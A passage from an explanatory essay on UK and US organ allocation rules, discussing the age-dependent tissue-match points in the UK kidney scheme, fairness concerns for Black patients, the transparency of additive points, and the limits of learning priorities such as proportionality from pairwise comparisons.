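| 40 | 1,285 | 3.5 years |
| 60 | 749 | 2.1 years |
| 75 | 1,278 | 3.5 years |

A tissue match therefore still counts for more in young adults than in people of 60. A patient with a poor match who has waited three years longer than one with a full match gets about 1,095 more points for waiting. If their other points are equal, the patient with the full match ranks higher when both are 20, and the one who has waited longer ranks higher when both are 60. This is the same kind of reversal as in the worked example, so no additive rule could reproduce it.

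According to NHSBT's *Kidney Offering Scheme*, the designers wanted to tailor tissue matching to age and to match the life expectancy of kidneys and patients more closely. Young patients need a kidney to last longer, which is a reason to value a match more for them, and that reason could also apply to other organs. It does not explain why the value rises again after about age 57. The policy does not explain this rise, which may be a side effect of using a cosine.

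Another part of the scheme looks like an interaction but amounts to a separate set of fixed points for each type of kidney. The lowest-risk patients get 1,000 points for the lowest-risk kidneys and none for the highest-risk ones, while the highest-risk patients get the reverse. All the candidates are competing for the same kidney, so its risk level is the same for each of them.

The points for tissue matching may fail the test of group fairness. Ali, Briggs and Krishnan (2026), in *HLA‐DR Matching in Kidney Transplantation*, analysed 25,094 UK transplants from 2008 to 2020. Across all patients, one mismatch in the HLA-DR tissue markers was associated with a 12% higher risk of transplant failure. Among Black patients, mismatches did not significantly predict failure, although the estimates for this smaller group are imprecise. Black patients were also less likely than white patients to receive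 a kidney with no DR mismatch (39% versus 46%). If matching does help Black patients less, the interaction with age concentrates the unfairness among young adults, because the scheme gives them the most points for a match.

Ali and colleagues recommend taking ethnicity into account, which could mean adding another interaction. That would conflict with the widespread view that race should not affect who gets a kidney. They think the likely cause is current tissue typing, which is too coarse to measure compatibility equally well in all groups. If so, more precise typing could solve the problem without using race, much as stating the children's ages could replace the interaction between dependents and the patient's age.

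The scheme's overall results are more reassuring. Richards (2024) reports in *2019 National Kidney Offering Scheme Four-Year Activity Review* that Black patients received 12% of transplants in the scheme's first four years, up from 9% in the previous four. Full matches fell from 10% of transplants to 3%. However, the scheme changed many rules at once, so these figures do not show the effect of the interaction alone.

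### Simple points or closer agreement with people's reasoning

The US system for allocating lungs is closer to a plain points system. The national organ transplant network defines a patient's composite allocation score, which runs from 0 to 100, as the sum of separate scores for different goals (OPTN, 2024). Because these scores are added, one goal cannot change the importance of another. But a single goal's score could still contain an interaction if it depends on several facts about the patient.

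The main argument for plain points is that they are transparent. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think that patients often deserve to know the reasons for decisions that affect their lives, and NICE says its credibility depends on explaining how it decides. Publishing a formula is not always enough, because few patients could work out their points from a cosine. A table of points by age would show the same interaction more clearly, and would probably have made the rise after 57 easier to notice.

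Plain points also make appeals easier. If a hospital records a patient's waiting time incorrectly, correcting it by a year changes the score by the same amount for everyone. In the UK scheme, correcting a patient's age can change the points for tissue match, age difference from the donor and risk group. The patient would need to see all three changes to know whether the error mattered.

How easily people can game a rule depends more on which facts it uses than on whether those facts interact. A patient could exaggerate how much an elderly parent relies on them, but would find it much harder to invent a child under 18. Sharp cut-offs also encourage manipulation. Under NICE's modifier, raising the estimated proportional shortfall from 0.94 to 0.95 can increase the weight on a treatment's benefits by 42%, so a company has a strong reason to argue for the higher estimate. An additive rule with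 cut-offs would have the same problem.

One reason to follow people's reasoning more closely is public support. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that people who pay for public hospitals have some right to see their values represented, and may be less willing to support hospitals that ignore those values. Fixed weights may reduce welfare only slightly on average, but their errors affect the same kinds of patient every time. An interaction seems worth keeping if it passes the tests and fits in a small table, but a slight improvement in predictions does not by itself justify making the rule harder to understand and challenge.

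### Priorities that depend on other decisions

People want some things from a rule that no patient's score can include. One example in Flanigan and Si's *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) is proportionality, which requires that each group get a certain share of the benefits. Whether giving a kidney to someone in one group makes the allocation more proportional depends on who gets the other kidneys.

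Their simplest example has two recipients, A and B, and two goods, say kidneys. Someone who cares only about equality gives a rule 1 point if each person gets a kidney and 0 if one person gets both. Giving the first kidney to A rather than B is better by 1 point if the second goes to B, and worse by 1 point if the second goes to A. A respondent who does not know where the second kidney will go, and considers both possibilities equally, therefore has no reason to prefer either person for the first.

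Flanigan and Si prove that pairwise comparisons cannot be used to learn how much people care about a priority like this one, where the possibilities balance exactly. If a respondent gives equality 90% of the weight and favouring a relative, A, 10%, only the preference for the relative affects the answers, so the fitted rule gives A both kidneys. By the respondent's own standards, that rule scores 0.1, while giving one kidney to each person would score 0.95.

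Answers can also be misleading when the possibilities do not balance. Suppose someone wants A to get 60% of the kidneys and B to get 40%, and scores a rule by subtracting the squared distance from each target:

| Allocation | Score |
|---|---|
| Both to A | −0.32 |
| One each | −0.02 |
| Both to B | −0.72 |

Choosing A improves the score by 0.70 if the other kidney goes to B, while choosing B improves it by only 0.30 if the other kidney goes to A. Someone who averages over the two possibilities will choose A for each kidney, and a model fitted to these answers will recommend giving both to A, even though the respondent would much prefer that each person get one.

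Adding interactions cannot solve this, because an interaction still uses only facts about the patients being compared. Flanigan and Si show that Bradley–Terry and similar models rest on the assumption that people can judge each case without knowing how the rule decides other cases. This limit differs from the one that holists about reasons describe, because even a score based on every fact about a patient would leave out those other decisions.

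The conclusion depends on how respondents imagine those other decisions. The proof assumes that people give no possible rule special treatment. Respondents might instead assume that the rest of the system works as it does today, and their answers could then reveal some concern for proportionality. A survey could make this explicit by telling respondents who received the previous hundred kidneys and varying that information.

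Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly about their priorities, then using comparisons to estimate the weights, while letting people say when they are torn. They found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 kidney interviews. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". A model fitted only to that participant's choice would treat it like a confident one. In one simulation with 25 questions, using reports of indecision reduced the average loss from bad decisions to 0.03% of the possible range, compared with at least 1.2% for methods that did not use them. But the simulated people reported their indecision fairly accurately, and Flanigan and Si note that real people might report indecision too often to avoid hard choices.

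Designers can also test a whole rule before adopting it. NHSBT compared possible kidney schemes by simulating four years of transplants, using records of 4,100 donors and more than 13,000 patients. Designers can use such a simulation to see how many kidneys each group would receive, then adjust the points. One rule in the current scheme subtracts 1,000 points from most patients with blood group B when the donor has group O. Patients with group O can receive kidneys only from group O donors, so the penalty leaves more of those kidneys for them.
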